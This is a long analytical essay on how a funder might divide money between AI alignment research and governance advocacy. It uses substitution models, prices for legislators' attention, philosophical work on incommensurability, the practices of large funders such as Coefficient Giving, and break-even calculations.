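If governance work and alignment research are perfect substitutes, headcounts and neglectedness don't matter, and all the money should go to whichever does more good per dollar. At the opposite extreme, they are strict complements. Suppose the world needs one governance worker for every ten alignment researchers, and a surplus of either is useless. With 600 researchers, it needs 60 governance workers. If it already has 500 governance workers, adding another achieves nothing. If it has only 56, adding one more does more good than adding any number of researchers, because extra researchers would achieve nothing.

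The case for treating political work and safety research as complements is fairly strong. A law that requires safety tests is of little use unless good tests exist, and a pause helps mainly if alignment research continues during it, which is why AI 2040 favors Plan A over a shutdown. But some safety techniques help without any law because companies want them anyway, and for those the two kinds of work are closer to substitutes.

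The head of CeSIA also argues that AI will speed up research more than it speeds up agreement between people, so human persuasion will become the scarcer input. This would make advocates more valuable relative to researchers only if research and governance are hard to substitute for each other (σ below 1). If AI makes each alignment researcher ten times as productive and there are 500 governance workers, the exchange rate rises from 1.4 to 14 with σ = 0.5. With σ = 1 it stays at 1.2, because the extra productivity raises the value of researchers and advocates equally, and with σ = 2 it falls from 1.1 to 0.35.

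### How many advocates for each researcher

Within governance, the advocate who counted 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates in the US argues that the expected value of the work is roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of the ideas and P is the power of the advocacy for them, so better ideas accomplish almost nothing if P is near zero.

Suppose Q is proportional to the number of researchers and P to the number of advocates. With 258 people in total, the product of Q and P is highest when half are researchers and half are advocates. Moving about 73 researchers into advocacy would reach that split and raise the product by 48%. If Q and P each grow with the square root of staff instead, the best split is the same, but the gain is only 22%.

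The head of CeSIA would like about one advocate per researcher, and perhaps three. In the Q × P model, three advocates per researcher is the right ratio only if P responds three times as strongly as Q to a given percentage increase in staff. He doesn't estimate how strongly either responds, but he gives reasons to think advocacy is scarce. He knows of fewer than five AI safety organisations that spend even part of their time engaging with the UN, and he says perhaps five people in France meet policymakers and journalists about AI safety.

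The advocate's second argument compares core staff with support staff. A surveyor helps a crew of 1,000 builders a great deal and a crew of two hardly at all, because the surveyor makes every builder more productive. If governance research matters only by making advocates more effective, a researcher who makes all 56 advocates 1% more effective is worth 0.56 of an advocate. To be worth one advocate, the researcher would have to make all 56 of them 1.8% more effective every year, on top of what 200 other researchers already contribute.

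Much published research is further from a decision than that. The advocate ranks work by how directly it changes the incentives of AI companies. Legislators and regulators come first, then the advocates who press them to act, then the people who draft bills for those advocates. The advocate would assign a tenth or a fifth of the field to drafting. Papers that comment on other people's proposals rank lower, and general surveys of AI risk lower still. Congressional offices often lacked basic facts. In December 2024, at least five were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers.

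The argument underrates research that people can reuse. Unlike the surveyor, who serves one crew, a good paper serves advocates in every country for years, and some papers reach politicians without an advocate. According to Axios, Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario. The head of CeSIA shows policymakers the same experiment on misaligned AI agents in every presentation and thinks it works better than earlier demonstrations. These examples support funding research that advocates can use, but they give much less support to funding the papers the advocate ranks lowest.

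The argument about governance research doesn't extend to alignment research. The advocate accepts that good safety techniques may spread without help, since developers generally want AI that follows instructions and engineers want to use the best methods. If so, the ratio of 3.6 can't be used to decide how to divide money between alignment research and advocacy.

The head of CeSIA doubts that techniques spread so easily. He cites ratings by the group SaferAI, in which the highest-rated company, Anthropic, scores 35% on safety practices. A company that adopted every good practice already in use in the industry would score 59%. Closing that 24-point gap requires only the adoption of existing practices, which competition discourages and a law could compel. The remaining 41 points are for practices that no company follows, and some of those may need research. Techniques that take little time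 or computing power and also improve the product probably do spread without advocacy, and advocacy matters most for techniques that take more of either.

### When attention does harm

Every price so far depends on attention lowering the risk. If a proposal would raise the risk, its Q in Q × P is negative, and stronger advocacy for it does more damage. That is a reason to fund research before advocacy, at least until someone has tested the proposal.

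In 2022 many people in AI safety decided that outreach would probably backfire because people would do it badly. Critics of ControlAI's plan worried more specifically about an arms race. One wrote that warnings about AI had helped lead to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that warning governments could start a race in the same way. On this view, a politician who learns that superintelligence could kill everyone also learns that it could be a weapon. One of ControlAI's authors replied that Sam Altman, an entrepreneur, and Dario Amodei, a researcher, had done what people in their jobs usually do. He argued that governments spread decisions among many people, which should favour caution once enough of them understand the danger. Another reader pointed out that politics had limited nuclear weapons, and the reply was that politics had also created them.

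Miotti and colleagues accept that vague attention is insufficient and sometimes harmful, because governments will settle for half-measures if people merely dislike AI. ControlAI stopped campaigning on deepfakes for this reason and now counts a lawmaker's statement only if it mentions extinction risk or preventing superintelligence. Miotti and colleagues cite environmentalism as a movement that won enormous attention, lost its focus and came to oppose nuclear power.

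The CeSIA essay's remedy is to ask for a specific policy, but this doesn't remove the risk, because officials can respond to the alarm without adopting the policy. Plan B, for example, calls for sabotaging China and spending the lead on safety. Lifland estimates that it carries a 50% risk of takeover, compared with 75% for Plan D. But AI 2040 warns that a government could easily carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown, which would combine Plan D's dangers with a higher risk of war. Lifland's table has no score for that version.

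A funder can subtract the expected harm from the campaign's benefit before calculating the cost per point of risk reduction. Suppose a successful warning that governments misread raises the risk by 20 points, an invented figure. ControlAI's 10% chance of a ban is worth 2.6 points on Greenblatt's numbers, so a 13% chance of this outcome would cancel the benefit. A 6% chance would raise the cost per point from $19 million to $36 million, and a 12% chance would raise it to $250 million, but nobody can estimate the chance precisely enough to tell 6% from 12%.

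The policy commentator Dean Ball raises the separate concern that early laws may lock in bad rules. Suppose a law cuts the risk of takeover by a tenth, and the harm from its mistakes is as bad as one extra percentage point of risk. For Greenblatt, who puts the risk at 45%, the law saves 4.5 points and is well worth having. For someone who puts it at 5%, the law saves half a point and does more harm than good. The two could agree about everything the law would do and still disagree about whether an hour of a senator's support for it has positive or negative value.

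## Testing the converted figures, and comparing without a common unit

People who agree that an hour of a legislator's attention does good can still put very different prices on it. The table lists each method's price for that hour, using figures for Congress where they exist, and converts it into hours of research at $160 each.

| Method | Price per legislator-hour | Hours of research | What the price measures |
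|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of an aide or member | $40–$87 | 0.25–0.5 | What the hour costs the public |
| Agenda space (invented inputs) | $250–$5,000 | 1.6–31 | What senators give up by staying in session |
| ControlAI's US briefings | $1,800 | 11 | What it costs to get the hour |
| ControlAI's UK briefings | $3,700 | 23 | What it costs to get the hour |
| AI lobbying fees in 2025, divided by 13,400 hours | $9,700 | 61 | What clients paid for each hour Congress spent on AI |
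| Expected fall in risk, on Lifland's figures | $2,600–$26,000 | 16–160 | The good the hour does |

The prices differ by a factor of 650, mostly because they measure different things. The figures based on pay and agenda space both estimate opportunity cost, the first to the public and the second to senators. Briefing costs are replacement costs. Only the last row estimates marginal value to the funder, which is the measure needed for a comparison with research.

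The 45-fold gap between an aide's pay and the cost of a US briefing is the product of two factors, neither of which depends on what the aide does after the meeting. The first is the adviser's time. ControlAI holds about 100 briefings per US staff-year, so a 45-minute briefing takes 20 hours of an adviser's work, and an hour with a legislator takes nearly 27. The second is the adviser's pay, which is about $67 an hour, or 1.7 times an aide's.

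Lobbying fees are another five times higher. Part of the gap arises because companies also lobby the executive branch, while the 13,400 hours cover only congressional aides' time. If half the fees went to lobbying the executive branch, the price falls to about $4,850. Lobbyists' higher pay and the sums their clients have at stake may explain the rest.

Averaging the prices doesn't help, because the result depends on which prices are included. The geometric mean of $40, $1,800 and $9,700 is about $890 (this is the usual average for figures that differ by large multiples). That is less than a US briefing costs, so research would get the money. Without the $40 pay figure, the mean is about $4,200, and advocacy would get the money.

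### Five tests

Five questions test whether a converted figure can help someone choose. Can the person using the figure move the resource from one use to another? Can the units be added together? Does anyone know whether one more unit would help or harm? Does the conversion rate stay steady long enough to use? Would another reasonable method rank the options in the same order?

The estimate that Congress's yearly attention to AI costs as much as 1.7 researchers describes an exchange no one can make, because a senator's hour can't be turned into an hour of alignment research. By contrast, a funder can pay an adviser instead of a researcher, and a Senate leader can move an hour from one bill to another.

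Two campaigns that cost $448,000 each cost $896,000 together, but hours of attention often don't add up this way, as in the earlier example of the security-audit proposal.

Anyone who puts a price on attention also assumes that more attention helps. In 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI policy grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder), didn't think anyone could be sure of that. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, he asked whether tighter rules in the US and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by favouring AI development in countries with lower safety standards.

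Michael Dickens, who reviewed AI safety projects for Rethink Priorities in 2025, is more optimistic. He found that peaceful protests tend to raise public support, and he infers that milder advocacy is unlikely to backfire, though he has no direct evidence for this. After a brief look at past regulation, he also thinks weak laws lead to strong ones more often than not. But the protest studies measured public opinion, whereas Muehlhauser worries that the law itself will do harm after advocates have won it, which can happen even if the law is popular.

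Rates also change on the research side. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and bringing people into the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). If the whole field's funding also rose sixfold from 2024 to 2026, the next dollar would do a sixth as much good under the k/R rule. The real fall may be smaller, because k may have risen. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that better AI models have made safety experiments more tractable. An exchange rate from 2024 is out of date whether or not k has risen.

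The order of the options depends on which figure the funder uses. Compared with the $1,800 cost of a US briefing, the pay figure favours research by a factor of 45, while the lobbying figure favours advocacy by a factor of five. Comparing the costs of similar campaigns is safer. For example, ControlAI's Canadian briefings cost less per hour than its British ones whether one counts only the advisers or adds the same share of other staff to both. But such comparisons don't always give a clear ranking, as with ControlAI and Zero Hour.

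| Use of the figure | Can the user reallocate? | Do units add up? | Is the direction known? | Is the rate stable? | Does the ranking survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgeting by researcher-year | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Within a factor of two | Yes, before quality weights |
| Costing an advocacy campaign | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Within a factor of four | Among similar campaigns |
| Valuing attention by pay | No | Only as a cost | No | Yes | No |
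| Valuing attention by lobbying fees | No | No | No | No | No |
| Valuing attention by agenda space | Only for whoever sets the agenda | No | No | No | No |
| Comparing expected falls in risk | Yes | Partly | Disputed | No | No |

The converted figures pass the tests for two uses, both in budgeting. A funder can estimate how many researchers or how many briefings $1 million buys, to within a factor of two to four. Using any price of attention as a measure of its value fails, for much the same reason that advertising value equivalents failed. Expected risk reduction is the right thing to measure, but its inputs are so uncertain that changing a single guess can change the answer.

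### Incommensurable and incomparable

Political attention and research might be comparable even if they have no common unit. Philosophers distinguish the claim that two things lack a common unit from the stronger claim that they cannot be compared.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find neither better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice, but often it doesn't.

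Ruth Chang, who edited *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997), uses the words differently. For her, two things are incommensurable if no single unit measures both, and incomparable if nothing true can be said about how they compare. Incommensurable things can still be comparable. For example, we can tell that Mozart was more creative than a hopeless painter without a unit of creativity. Chang also argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal.

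The funder's hesitation looks like Raz's example. Someone torn between a $1 million grant for research and one for advocacy would probably stay torn if the advocacy grant grew by $10,000. But the cause is different, because this funder wants only a lower risk of catastrophe and both grants are means to it. Knowing exactly how much each grant would lower the risk would settle the choice. The grants are comparable in principle but hard to compare in practice, because nobody knows their effects and so there is no usable common unit.

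Someone with several aims could face true incomparability. A committee chair choosing between a hearing on AI and one on procurement fraud has to weigh safety against honest spending, and even full information might not settle the choice. A funder who values public debate about AI for its own sake, regardless of its effect on the risk, is in a similar position.

Raz also thought that some things lose their character if people trade them for money. For example, a person willing to sell a friendship hasn't understood what friendship is. A lawmaker's attention is partly like this, since a lawmaker who sells it is taking a bribe, which helps explain why it has no market price. A funder can still decide how much to spend on the salaries of people who ask lawmakers for meetings.

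### Separate accounts and bottlenecks

The simplest way to do without a common unit is to keep money, people and attention in separate accounts and compare like with like.

| Account | Alignment research | Governance advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $157 million from Coefficient Giving alone in 2025 | About $25 million, if each of the 79 staff costs $320,000 |
| People | About 600 in September 2025 | 79 at advocacy organisations |
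| Attention | Needs AI companies to adopt its results | About 40 members of Congress have discussed AGI or loss of control in public, and about three push for safety at some cost |

The colleague who advised the funder against advocacy used the tally of attention to answer a question about money, and advocacy has far less money than research.

The accounts show how much of each resource there is, but to decide what to add, the funder also needs to know which one is limiting the work, and that changes over time. Berger writes that by early 2025 technical safety no longer lacked useful lines of research but was short of money and talent. By 2026 Coefficient Giving named its own staff time as the main limit. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by a Coefficient Giving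 staff member.

A commenter on that post found this hard to believe, and named five organisations that could put another $10 million to good use. The reply was that a good group may have a funding gap because it wants other donors, because Coefficient Giving's staff haven't had time to look at it again, or because its next dollar would do some good but less than Coefficient Giving requires. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants there, said spending was also slow because his team found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund when it looked for opportunities it was missing.

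A funder with $1 million doesn't share Coefficient Giving's shortage of staff time, because choosing between two grants takes little of it. The choice depends more on whether the recipient is short of money. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $1 million would cover about ten days of that. PauseAI US, which organises protests and letter-writing in favour of halting the most advanced AI development, projected a budget of $440,000 in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, so $1 million would pay for more than two years of its work. Money is probably scarcer at PauseAI US, though a group with three staff might struggle to spend a large grant quickly and well.

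### How large funders explain their split

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists eleven funders that, by its figures, gave about $550 million in 2025, expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, and have about 110 staff in total. Its compiler warns that many numbers are best guesses and that some money is counted twice. None of the funders' accounts described here gives a formula for dividing money between research and advocacy.

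Coefficient Giving comes closest to stating a principle. Berger writes that it has tried to equalise marginal returns, so that another dollar does about as much good in any of its funds. Applying that principle to AI would require the exchange rate e, or at least a judgement in its place. But he describes the AI grants as a diversified set of bets with no single theory of how to make AI go well. He also wants to put less effort into marginal trade-offs, because many of the best grants far exceeded the minimum standard once someone had founded an organisation to receive them.

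Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* divides the work into visibility (finding out what AI systems can do), safeguards and capacity. Each category mixes technical and policy work, so safeguards include both training methods and national legislation. A dangerous-capability test could count as research because engineers build it, or as governance because a law might require it. Berger and Oehlsen also fund people who disagree with each other. Two groups they supported published papers that pointed to opposite answers on whether AI helps people make biological weapons. Backing both sides is a reasonable response to Muehlhauser's doubt, since a funder who can't tell whether a policy helps or harms gains more from finding out than from pushing for it.

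An outsider can't work out the split from the totals. The description of the $351 million for 2025 lists technical safety, security and bringing people into the field, but not policy. The bulletin's compiler counted about $400 million from public grants in two of Coefficient Giving's funds. The difference of about $50 million might be policy work, or it might come from classifying grants differently.

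Smaller funders explain even less. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, calls US policy advocacy an underfunded priority in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* lists technical safety and governance together as the new fund's main focus.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave about $35 million in 2025, has a more explicit procedure. Its evaluators estimate how much good each further dollar would do at each applicant, and the fund combines the estimates. Suppose an evaluator values an advocacy group's first $300,000 at 10 per dollar and anything beyond it at 4. The evaluator values a research group's first $300,000 at 6, its next $300,000 at 5, and anything beyond that at 3. Spending $1 million on the highest values first sends $400,000 to advocacy and $600,000 to research. These values are a common unit, but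 only on that evaluator's own scale. The evaluator has to state how fast returns fall, but no one has to put a dollar value on a senator's time.

### Ranking advocacy above research

Dickens ranks advocacy above research without converting either into the other. In his 2025 report, he argues that advocacy is much more neglected and that many funders are already looking for neglected research ideas. He also thinks research pays off too slowly if transformative AI arrives within a decade. To compare their chances of success, he notes that SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, passed the legislature and failed only because the governor vetoed it, while he thinks alignment is nowhere near solved.

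Dickens admits that his evidence on neglect is thin, since he made no serious attempt to measure the two kinds of work. He relied partly on an AI research tool that found about twice as many researchers as policy staff, with twice the budget. He thinks the true ratio is more lopsided, because most of the "policy" work it counted was research or had nothing to do with extinction. Rethink Priorities, which prepared the report's summary, estimates that putting safety ideas into practice gets less than a tenth of the funding that research does. Under the k/R rule, advocacy comes out ahead at a ratio of two unless research is at least twice as tractable, and at a ratio of ten unless research is at least ten times as tractable. Much of the argument therefore depends on tractability, about which Dickens offers opinions but little data.

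In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), he gave an 80% chance that policy work was the more promising approach. That probability can't decide a grant by itself, because the choice also depends on how much good each option might do. Suppose $1 million of research does one unit of good, and the same amount spent on advocacy has an 80% chance of doing 1.2 units and a 20% chance of doing 0.1. Advocacy would probably do more good, but its expected value is 0.98 units, so research is slightly better in expectation.

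Dickens also built a rough model, in which policy was about three times as cost-effective as research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000, and assuming a nearly even chance of solving alignment without government help lowered it below one. He says he chose policy first and would have adjusted the model if it had given a different answer, so it isn't independent support for his choice. The model is more useful for showing what someone would have to believe to choose research.

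He compares a donation to a vote, which matters only if it breaks a tie. A simplified version of his model shows why the ratio moves so much. Suppose solving alignment would take $100 billion, give or take a factor of ten for one standard deviation, and the field will spend $1 billion. Success then requires the cost to fall two standard deviations below the central guess, which has a chance of about 2%. Another $1 million adds

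0.054 × (1 / ln 10) × ($1 million / $1 billion) = 0.0023 percentage points

where 0.054 is the height of the bell curve at two standard deviations. If the central guess is $1 billion instead, success is an even bet, the height is 0.399, and the same money adds 0.017 points. That is seven times as much, enough to turn a threefold advantage for policy into an advantage for research.

The width of the uncertainty matters even more. If one standard deviation is a factor of two instead of ten, and the central guess is still $100 billion, another $1 million of research does over 100 million times less good than it would with the wider uncertainty. Someone who expects alignment to be very expensive should therefore give research almost nothing only if they are confident in that estimate.

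In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Dickens planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US. He prefers lobbying to protest in the abstract, but most of the evidence about lobbying comes from the people doing it, and he doesn't trust them to assess themselves, whereas he could read independent studies of protests. Choosing grants by how well a donor can judge them is sensible, though it favours whatever researchers happen to have studied. He also concedes that he has no strong argument that campaigning for a pause is the least bad plan.

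The ranking also depends on how he draws the categories, since almost any project looks neglected if its category is small enough. By the same reasoning about neglect, he finds that work on making AI good for animals may rank above AI safety as a whole, because it gets so little money. He still gives to advocacy, partly because the kinds he favours may be even more neglected.

One objection to moving resources from research to advocacy is that few people can do both jobs. Someone who studies the inside of neural networks is unlikely to be good at persuading a committee chair, and a former Senate aide can't take over the experiments. This is a strong objection to treating an advocate as worth some number of researchers, because one is rarely exchanged for the other, but a weaker objection to moving money. An advocacy group would mostly use a grant to hire people from politics and other campaigns,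 and the researchers would stay where they are. But if only a few good advocates want the work, extra money will go to higher salaries or worse hires, and the headcounts don't show this.

### Break-even analysis

In a break-even analysis, the funder finds the value of an uncertain quantity at which two options are equally good, then asks whether the true value is likely to be above or below it. Dickens gives an example in passing when he says that he would rather spend $100 million on media projects than spend $50 million on psychology research and $50 million on media projects that use it. If returns are constant, the research is worth funding only if it makes media spending more than twice as effective. The funder can consider whether that is likely without estimating the value of reaching a viewer.

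The funder's $1 million can be treated in the same way. If the testing law is again worth $20 million of research, advocacy matches research when $1 million raises the law's chance by

$1 million / $20 million = 5 percentage points

and no one needs to price an hour of attention. At ControlAI's US costs, $1 million pays for about 740 briefings of 45 minutes, enough to see all 535 congressional offices once and about 200 of them twice. The question is whether doing that would raise the law's chances by five points. Counting riders, perhaps 6% of bills become law, so the grant would have to nearly double an ordinary bill's chances. That seems unlikely from briefings alone, and research looks like the better choice.

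| Research the funder would give up for the law | Rise in the law's chance that $1 million must buy |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 5 points |
| $50 million | 2 points |
| $100 million | 1 point |
| $400 million | 0.25 points |

The answer changes for a funder who values the law more. One who would trade $400 million of research for it should probably choose advocacy, because the grant would need to raise the law's chance of passing by only a quarter of a percentage point, which is plausible. Two people who disagree about the grant can use the table to find out whether they disagree about how much advocacy would raise the law's chances or about how much the law is worth.

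Some corrections mean the campaign has to achieve more per dollar. If it has a 2% chance of provoking a reaction as harmful as the law is helpful, it has to raise the law's chance of passing by seven percentage points instead of five. Taxes have a similar effect. An American donor in the top bracket can deduct a gift to a research charity, so giving $1 million costs the donor about $650,000. A gift to a group that lobbies without limit isn't deductible, so for the same personal cost that group gets $650,000 and has to achieve the five-point increase with the smaller sum.

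The method also works on ControlAI's claim that $50 million would buy a 10% chance of an international ban, or 0.2 points per $1 million. If research costs $17 million per point of risk and a ban lowers the risk by 33 points, as in the corrected version of Lifland's figures, $1 million has to add about 0.18 points to the chance of a ban to match research. ControlAI's estimate meets that requirement only if it is at most 1.1 times too high. If research costs $50 million per point, the requirement drops to 0.06 points, and the estimate can be more than three times too high and still meet it. A threefold error would not be surprising, because the estimate is based mostly on gut feeling.

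A funder close to the break-even point can pay to learn more before deciding. Advocates can't brief all 535 congressional offices at once, so they could brief them in random order and, halfway through, compare the briefed offices with those still waiting. If 15% of the briefed members had spoken publicly about AI risk and 7% of the waiting ones had, the difference would be too large to put down to chance, but a difference between 9% and 7% could easily be chance. Members talk to each other, so the comparison would probably understate the effect. The funder would then have an estimate of how many public statements the briefings produced, but would still have to judge how much a statement raises the chance of a law.
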